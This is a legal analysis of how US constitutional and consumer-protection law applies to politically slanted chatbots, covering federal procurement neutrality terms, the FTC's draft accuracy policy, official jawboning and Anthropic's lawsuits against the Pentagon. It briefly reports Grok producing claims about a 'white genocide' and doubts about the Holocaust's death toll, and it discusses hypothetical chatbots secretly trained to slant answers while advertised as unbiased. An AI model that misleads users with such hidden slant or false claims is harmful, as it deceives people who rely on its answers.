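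That 2013 case, usually shortened to *AOSI*, concerned groups that fight HIV/AIDS abroad. According to the Free Speech Center, Congress barred them from spending their funding on promoting the legalisation of prostitution and required them to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement by 6 votes to 2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a programme pays for and conditions that use funding to control speech outside the programme. A group that has to profess a belief to get a grant can't express the opposite belief when it spends its own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) reads the case as leaving the government wide latitude over the message inside a federal programme but none outside it.

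*Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) shows that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech even within a programme it funds. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people but forbade those lawyers to challenge welfare laws. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction by 5 votes to 4. The lawyers spoke for their clients, often against the government, so their arguments could not be the government's own message. The restriction also kept relevant arguments from judges.

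*Velazquez* hardly affects a chatbot that works for agency staff. It would matter if the government paid for a chatbot to serve someone else's interests, for example by helping veterans appeal decisions on their benefits. If the contract barred that chatbot from suggesting that a decision was discriminatory, the veteran would be in much the same position as a legal-aid client whose lawyer could not raise the best argument.

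### One model for every customer

Most federal purchases will look more like *Rust* than *Velazquez*, so a company's best chance is to argue that the order controls speech outside the contract. Some of the wording supports that argument, since the order covers how a company "developed" its model, and GSA's final clause covers how a contractor designs, trains and configures one. If the same training produces the public chatbot, a demand about training affects the public too. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) gives an example: a college student researching climate change is likely to get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets.

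Some supporters wanted federal purchasing to shape the wider AI industry. An outside adviser who helped officials define "woke AI" wrote in City Journal that companies remain free to choose any ideology, but that federal contracts would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that, at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) also predicted that the size of federal purchasing would affect the whole industry.

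These statements are good evidence of what the order's supporters hoped for, but they probably don't make the order unconstitutional. The policy requirement in *AOSI* legally bound the whole organisation, while the order binds only the model that an agency buys, and the company can sell a different one to everybody else. Similarly, if a large state sets standards for its school textbooks and a publisher makes the commercial choice to print the same edition for the whole country, the state has influenced what children elsewhere read but hasn't regulated it.

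The government's position is strongest if a company can realistically make a separate version of its model for the government, and it usually can. A system prompt for government accounts costs almost nothing. A version with its own post-training costs more, because the company has to test and update it alongside the public one. Pretraining a second model would be extremely expensive, but the neutrality terms should rarely require it, since post-training can shift a model's political lean considerably.

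Two older cases suggest that a separate version would satisfy a court:

- In *Rust*, the clinics had to keep their abortion work physically and financially separate from the funded project. The Supreme Court accepted this, so extra cost alone is unlikely to make a condition unconstitutional.
- In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, even with private money. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, pointing out that it would silence a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants. It added that Congress could have let stations editorialise through separate affiliates.

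In *AOSI*, by contrast, Roberts didn't think affiliates solved the problem, because a group that professed one belief while its affiliate professed another would look hypocritical. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that sells two versions of a product with different settings, since neither sale requires it to profess anything. It would apply if a contract required the company to adopt a neutrality policy for its whole business. An agency would also have a weak legal case if it rejected a compliant government version because it disliked the company's public chatbot.

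The Brennan Center worries that officials could threaten a provider's contracts if an offensive answer went viral. A separate version for the government would not help, because the complaint would be about the public product. Such a threat would raise a question of retaliation law, which protects contractors as well as other speakers. Procurement rules also limit what officials can do. In *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case*, which concerns a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of Claude, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the government can stop buying from a company whenever it wants but must do so through the system Congress built.

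Separate versions are also harder for outsiders to check. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy points out that the public can't see what is in the government versions of commercial models, or the results of any tests. Researchers can check a public chatbot for political lean with a few thousand questions. If an agency had a version that avoided research on systemic racism, outsiders might never find out.

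### Vague terms and uneven enforcement

Critics across the political spectrum dislike the discretion the order gives agencies. R Street's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* raises concerns about government overreach, though the think tank otherwise welcomed the administration's AI plan. The Brennan Center argues that agency leaders could use the ban on partisan judgments to make companies suppress reporting about security lapses. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

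Vagueness alone probably won't defeat the contract terms. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it chose which artists to fund. The Court accepted that such words would be a problem in a criminal law but held that imprecision matters less when the government is a patron. It also left room for a challenge if the agency used subjective criteria to penalise particular viewpoints. A company that lost a contract would therefore need evidence of how officials had applied the terms to other companies.

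The government can reply that more precise terms might be worse, because OMB would have to publish approved answers on race and sex to remove all doubt about what counts as "ideological dogma". Trump instead told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive, account for technical limits and give vendors latitude. GSA then required only reasonable efforts from vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that the shorter clause offers less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

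How agencies treat Grok will be an early test of fairness. Hickok's organisation and others warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and output that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. According to Hickok, the administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people can access. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh", but Hickok had found no sign of any as of March 2026.

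Part of this has an innocent explanation. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, before OMB had written its memo, and agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok considers that a massive loophole because most leading developers already had contracts. If an agency dropped a left-leaning model for bias but kept Grok despite similar evidence of bias, the dropped model's developer would have a much better case that neutrality was a pretext.

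Hickok's other main objection is that vendors evaluate their own models. OMB asks for a company's own test scores without requiring an independent evaluation, and it doesn't specify how detailed a model card must be. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and its later card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Users' complaints also go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them. Hickok is a little harsh on this last point, because OMB also requires each agency to give its own staff a way to report violations.

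GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses the objection, since a company can't choose the questions. But a secret test gives officials the discretion that critics fear, because a company can't dispute a result it doesn't understand. The March draft didn't even require GSA to share the results. Publishing the whole test, however, would let companies train on it. GSA could limit both problems by publishing its definition of ideological content and its grading rules, keeping the questions secret, and showing each company the answers that failed.

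## Can regulators treat political slant as consumer deception?

Consumer protection law applies to every company that sells to the public, not only to those with neutrality terms in a federal contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and states have similar laws. If selling a politically slanted chatbot can be deceptive, regulators can act against its developer without a new law from Congress.

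### The test for deception

The FTC's 1983 test for deception requires it to show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. Advertising a watch as waterproof when it fails in the shower easily meets this test. The FTC need not show that any particular customer was deceived, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes.

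How much evidence the FTC needs depends on the kind of claim. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, describe the main rules:

- The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, because a company wouldn't advertise something its customers don't care about.
- For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement and may use surveys to find out how people understand it.
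- For an omission, it can presume that consumers were misled in areas such as health and safety. Elsewhere it usually needs evidence of what they expected.
- It generally ignores puffery, such as "the best coffee in town", which nobody can prove false.

### Missouri's letters

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to apply the state's consumer protection law to chatbots in July 2025. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". In letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, Bailey suggested that ranking Trump last might violate the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids deception in selling or advertising goods and services.

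Bailey demanded internal records on whether the companies had suppressed or down-ranked material to produce a curated answer. Read broadly, this demand could cover most of the records of a language model's development, since developers choose and weight text at every stage of training.

The letter to Microsoft mistakenly called on the company to explain a ranking of the presidents that its chatbot, Copilot, never gave. The website had reported that Copilot declined to rank them.

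Bailey's legal theory was also weak. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is largely an opinion, and an unwelcome opinion doesn't show that customers were misled about the product. He would have had to prove that the companies had told customers something false about how their chatbots reach such judgements. He left in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI, without having sued any of the four companies over the rankings.

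### The FTC's argument

The FTC has since developed a fuller version of the theory. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". In response, the FTC (2026) announced a draft policy statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on July 7.

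The draft's argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies promise to aim for the best answer. The FTC quotes their marketing, in which xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It infers a promise, partly explicit and partly implicit, to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers believe the promise. They use chatbots for health, money, education and relationships, and the FTC states that over 90% of the time they accept the answers without further checking.
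3. A hidden aim breaks the promise. For example, a developer might secretly train a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, or put "equity" ahead of accuracy. The company's motive makes no difference.
4. Honest errors don't break it. Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods because of their technical limits, and the companies promised only to try. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often this happens.
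5. Disclosure prevents the deception. A company may pursue other aims if it tells users clearly. A line in the terms of service won't do, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the more the aim would surprise people.

The reasoning works for a company that advertises accuracy and secretly trains its model to distort facts. The evidence about ordinary consumers is much weaker. The 90% figure comes from a Forbes column on Anthropic's research, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues reply that the users who didn't check may have been busy or lazy. The 8.7% presumably also leaves out people who checked an answer elsewhere.

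Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect and no data on complaints. They add that the promises the FTC quotes, "truth-seeking" and "safe", are different, which suggests that companies compete by openly offering different products.

Excluding hallucinations also narrows the theory. Like Trump's purchasing order, the draft targets deliberate steering, so a bad score on a political test would not prove a violation. The FTC would need evidence of the company's intent, such as rating guidelines or internal messages.

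The FTC could still investigate without such evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's blog post *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that any perceived bias could prompt an inquiry, including into businesses that adapt another company's model. Such a business might have to answer for behaviour it didn't create and can't fully control.

Comments on the proposed policy statement closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC appears not to have adopted, changed or withdrawn it by early December. A final version would not bind anyone by itself. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. But the FTC doesn't need a final statement to sue, because it would bring the case under Section 5.

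### Can the FTC override Colorado's law?

In his order, Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law, which he said could "force AI models to produce false results". The law mainly covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and lending, rather than political conversation. It made AI companies responsible for avoiding "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended uneven results for protected groups. The FTC is concerned that a developer might, for example, alter an accurate scoring tool to even out results between groups, then keep selling it as accurate.

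The law never took effect in that form. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), xAI challenged it in federal court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On April 27 the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any amended version, until the state finished writing its rules and the court ruled on the challenge.

Colorado then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, enacted on May 14, according to Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). The new law gives consumers disclosures and other rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. Violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though the April order may delay enforcement. The FTC wrote in its draft that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" because developers could be liable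 for discrimination by their customers.

The Federal Trade Commission Act doesn't expressly displace state law, so the FTC relies on an implied conflict. Courts recognise one when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC argues, correctly, that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers. But under the draft's own disclosure rule, a developer could obey both laws by changing its model to satisfy Colorado and telling customers it had done so.

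Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could reply that Colorado's law obstructs Section 5 by making hidden changes more likely. This would greatly extend the doctrine, because almost any legal duty gives a company something it might prefer to hide. The ACLU (2026) adds that judges analyse such conflicts themselves rather than accept an agency's view, and that the FTC has no evidence that consumers expect AI systems to break discrimination laws. The draft therefore does not displace state law by itself, though the FTC could test its theory in a lawsuit.

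### Objections from left and right

Some of the FTC's critics share its dislike of state AI laws. The free-market R Street Institute agrees that differing state rules burden interstate commerce, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws. But its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) opposes "algorithmic speech policing" at the federal level. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that Colorado's law threatens free speech, but objects to the agency making itself the arbiter of truth.

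Like the ACLU and the EFF, these groups object that the FTC can't decide whether an answer is ideologically distorted without first deciding what an undistorted answer would be. The ACLU considers this the same rebalancing of private speech that the Supreme Court rejected in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Public Knowledge and its co-authors imagine the policy applied to newspapers, which also claim to aim at the truth and have readers who rely on them. Few people would accept a federal agency ordering a newspaper to drop its hidden agenda or print a disclaimer.

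In 2004 the progressive group MoveOn asked the FTC to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Szóka and colleagues recount that the chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because the FTC could not assess the slogan without assessing the network's news coverage. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by PragerU, a conservative media group, that YouTube had falsely advertised its commitment to free speech, because the court considered YouTube's statements opinion or puffery.

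Cato contrasts such slogans with the cases the FTC cites as precedents. The companies in those cases had claimed that a product prevented disease without a study to support it, charged people without their consent, or hidden fees after promising there were none. A regulator can check each of these, but it can hardly disprove OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more useful and reliable.

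Cato also worries about how far the theory extends. It notes that in February 2026 the FTC warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. Cato argues that even safety measures could count as deception, and gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which sent some sensitive questions to less capable models. This example is less convincing because the draft allows such measures if the company clearly discloses them.

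The draft's examples make the First Amendment problem worse because "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" are causes associated with the left, and the FTC gives no matching example from the right. Public Knowledge and its co-authors warn that a later commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

### A company that advertises "unbiased answers"

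The best reply to these objections is that a false claim of neutrality is ordinary false advertising. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech (speech that does little more than propose a sale) if it is misleading. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to defend its policy on this ground.

The ACLU welcomes action against false claims about AI products. Public Knowledge and its co-authors approve of past FTC cases over claims about an AI-text detector's accuracy, a chatbot's ability to replace a lawyer, and an AI weapons scanner. These critics disagree with the FTC over whether a claim about politics can be shown to be false in the same way.

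Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot with the slogan "unbiased answers". Unknown to subscribers, its owners oppose a carbon tax, and confidential guidelines require raters to mark down any answer, even an accurate one, that makes the tax look attractive.

The company would call its slogan puffery, like Fox's. The FTC would answer that reasonable customers take "unbiased" to mean at least that the company isn't secretly working for one side. If a survey confirmed this, the guidelines would show that the claim was false, and the FTC wouldn't need to decide whether a carbon tax is a good idea or where the neutral answer lies. Because the claim is express, the FTC could presume that it mattered to customers.

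A similar distinction decided part of *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), which concerned a book marketed as a way to reverse diabetes. Szóka and colleagues explain that the judge refused to assess whether the book's medical theories had enough scientific support. But she found two false claims in the advertising: that the method had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of the book was entirely about diet, and that it was "scientifically proven", although there was no evidence of scientific testing.

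Szóka and colleagues read the case as a narrow exception for health claims that are easy to disprove. They argue that the FTC can't "police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". This is persuasive when a company makes a claim about its chatbot's answers. It is much less so when the claim is about what the company did, because rating guidelines either contain a political instruction or they don't. Small changes to the example therefore make a large difference:

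| Advertisement | What happened in training | What the FTC would have to prove | Likely prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We never train for political goals" | Secret guidelines against the tax | That the guidelines exist and were used | Good |
| "Unbiased answers" | Secret guidelines against the tax | That customers take the slogan as a claim about the company's aims | Fair |
| "Unbiased answers" | An accidental lean | That the answers are biased, on a test the court accepts | Poor |
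| "A helpful assistant" | Secret guidelines against the tax | That customers expect any chatbot to be free of hidden political aims | Poor without good survey evidence |

The FTC's draft is most defensible in the first two cases, but it also covers the last one, where the FTC relies on a promise the company never explicitly made.

A contractor might describe its model as a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" only because a federal contract requires it to. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC couldn't base a deception case on such a statement, since the company didn't choose to make it. At the least, the FTC would lose its usual reason for presuming that customers care about the claim.

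### What a company can be made to disclose

The FTC presents disclosure as the easy way to comply, but a required disclosure is also compelled speech. The main precedent in the government's favour is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

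The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled 5–4 against California, holding that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

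A notice about a chatbot's political aims would describe the company's own product, which avoids one of the problems in *NIFLA*, but it would still be hard to defend as uncontroversial. A developer that adjusts its model's answers about race probably thinks the changes make them more accurate, so requiring it to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would make it endorse its critics' opinion. Public Knowledge and its co-authors cite a 2015 appeals court decision against making a company "publicly condemn itself".

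The FTC could reply that it compels nothing, because a company can avoid the notice by dropping the false claim. That argument holds for the slogan "unbiased answers". But according to the ACLU, the draft also bases consumers' expectations on the "inherent value proposition" of AI as a tool for solving problems. Deleting a slogan wouldn't remove that expectation, so on the FTC's theory a company would have to change the model or publish the notice, even if it had never claimed to be neutral.

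Public Knowledge and its co-authors think a requirement to publish existing facts would have a better chance in court. A company could list its training data sources or publish its system prompt, which it has already written, without taking a position on its own bias. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

This would expose a political instruction in the prompt, but not one used in training. The company that opposed the carbon tax could publish its whole system prompt without revealing its guidelines for raters. A law could also require companies to publish those guidelines, but it would be safer constitutionally if it required the existing text rather than the company's account of its political views. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined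 and handled categories such as hate speech, because the law forced them to express views on politically charged subjects.

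## When do official threats and retaliation break the First Amendment?

An official can change what a chatbot tells people without filing a lawsuit. A phone call or social media post may be enough if the company fears what the official could do next. Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade a company but not coerce it. It also bars them from punishing a company for what it has already said.

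### Persuasion and coercion

In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone, but it told distributors in its notices that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list. He stopped selling the books and returned his unsold copies. Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for them. It reasoned that people don't lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threats of prosecution, even if the law leaves them free to do so.

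*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in the company's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It considered four factors that lower courts had developed:

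- the wording and tone of the official's message
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message refers to harmful consequences if the company refuses.

No single factor decides a case. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA, even though some of the insurance policies did break New York law. So the Federal Trade Commission could not offer to drop a sound false-advertising case against a chatbot company in exchange for friendlier answers about the president.

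A company may win on this principle and still get no money. When *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges ruled in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

Officials' letters about chatbots show how these factors apply. In August 2024, five state election chiefs, four Democrats and a Republican, asked Elon Musk to fix Grok after it gave users wrong ballot deadlines. They named no penalty and had little power over his company, so their letter looks like persuasion. The Missouri prosecutor who wrote about chatbots' rankings of presidents demanded records and suggested that the answers might already be illegal. He could defend his letters by saying that investigating deception was his job. A judge would then have to decide whether he had a plausible case or was threatening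 one to change the answers.

### Why a chatbot user would struggle to sue

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused Biden administration officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

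Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the pressure and had often used their own judgement. The pressure had also largely faded by the time of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that a particular official would probably cause a platform to restrict them again. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought one plaintiff, a health activist whom Facebook had repeatedly restricted, had shown enough.

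A chatbot user would find this even harder. Suppose an agency head attacks a chatbot for discussing research on systemic racism, and a month later the chatbot stops discussing it. The user would need to show that the attack caused the change. That would be difficult because companies often replace their models, and the same model can answer a question differently from one day to the next. An order against the official also might not help, because the company could keep the retrained model.

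The user also cannot point to a deleted post. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* claimed a right to read what other people would have posted, and Barrett rejected this as far too broad without a specific connection to a particular speaker. A paying subscriber might claim such a connection to the company, but no court has settled whether that would be enough. A dated record of changes to the system prompt would help, since an edit made the day after an official's demand is decent evidence that the demand caused it.

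The company is a much better plaintiff than its users, because it knows which officials contacted it and what it changed. But it may prefer to comply quietly if it wants government contracts or approval for a merger, and its users may then have no way to challenge the pressure in court.

### Pressure from both parties

In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and the suppression of lawful speech. The recipients included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Musk's xAI. A December 2024 report by the committee's staff had already accused the administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech.

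In the clearest admission the committee obtained, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in September 2025 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it about users' COVID-19 videos that did not break its rules. The committee appears not to have published a case in which a Biden official threatened a company over a language model's answers. The administration did influence AI developers more openly. In July 2023, for example, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Critics can fairly call that political pressure, but the commitments are weak evidence of coercion because they were public and carried no stated penalty.

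Jordan's inquiry was itself an official's demand about speech, and his committee can issue subpoenas. A company would have trouble challenging the inquiry because the Constitution largely shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

The Trump administration's threats have been more public. In a post on February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help agencies stop using its products. The post meets at least three of the four factors, since it was hostile, came from a president with power over the company, and named the consequences. But it didn't demand different answers from Claude, and the lawsuit that followed was mainly about retaliation.

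### Punishing contractors for their opinions

The Supreme Court set the rule for government contractors in two 7–2 decisions on the same day in 1996. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners in the local press. He sued after they ended his contract, and in *Wabaunsee County v. Umbehr* the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their work because of such criticism. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city had dropped a company from its list of towing companies after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed the mayor's opponent. The Court ruled for the owner.

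Governments can still drop a contractor for bad work or for rejecting terms they need. Judges also weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its services well, so officials have more leeway with contractors than with ordinary citizens. An agency could therefore reject a model for failing its accuracy tests, but generally not because the developer's chief executive campaigned for Democrats. *Umbehr* left open whether the rule protects a company bidding for its first contract, but some appeals courts have applied it to refusals to award contracts.

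### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon is the main test of these rules for an AI developer. It concerns limits on how the military may use Claude, not how Claude answers political questions.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

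On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

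More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. She said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

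To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech. Lin found the motive in the government's own words. In a March 2 memo, the Pentagon wrote that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

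The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the same two restrictions had applied for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. On March 4, the day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin declined to apply the more lenient test for contractors, because banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic goes well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

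Lin also ruled for Anthropic because the government had denied it notice and a chance to respond, and because Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law he cited. According to MeriTalk, she ruled against final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

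Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, disagreed. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave that uncertainty more weight. It reviewed only an exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law, since Congress had assigned review of such exclusions to that court. On September 25 it ruled against Anthropic 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

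| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and a designation under an older procurement law | An exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
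| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

The two findings about motive conflict less than they seem to. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term, so the refusal can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why the health department had to stop too or why a military contractor couldn't buy Claude for unrelated work. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those broader measures, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing.

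The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, though it doesn't oblige any agency to buy Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

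### What the rulings mean for political lean

Neither court decided whether Claude's answers are protected speech. Lin also expressly left open Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination. A ruling on that claim would have been the most useful part for a dispute over a model's political lean.

Her reasoning about retaliation applies well to disputes over political neutrality. If a company publicly defended how its chatbot discusses race, and the president responded by banning its products across the government, the company could rely on the same test. Angry posts about its ideology would again be evidence of motive. The case would be harder if the government objected only to the chatbot's answers, because the company would first have to show that those answers are its speech.

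The D.C. Circuit's reasoning helps the government when a company refuses a neutrality clause, since an agency can describe the refusal as a contract dispute. The majority also treated training as a way for a developer to manipulate its model, and wrote that whether this creates a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An official might try to extend this reasoning to political training, such as when a model declines questions about immigration that a military analyst needs answered. The court didn't go that far, and the Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

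In one respect, a company might have a stronger case in a dispute over its model's political lean than in one over how the model is used. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, published by Dorf on Law (2026), argues that refusing to let one's product be used in a certain way is not in itself speech. But a demand that a company create expression it objects to could raise a claim like the web designer's in *303 Creative*. An order to make Claude argue differently about abortion is closer to such a demand than an order to let it help with surveillance.

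### The White House's proposal

Three weeks after Trump's post about Anthropic, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI companies to ban, add or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also proposes redress for Americans when agencies censor or dictate AI content. The framework is a set of recommendations, so nobody can sue under it.

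A company can ask a judge to stop an unconstitutional threat, but since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it generally can't win damages from a federal official for First Amendment retaliation. Congress could fill that gap by allowing damages against the agency itself. It couldn't remove the standing requirement applied in *Murthy*, which comes from the Constitution, but it could make agencies publish their communications with AI companies. That would help users show who caused a change to a model.

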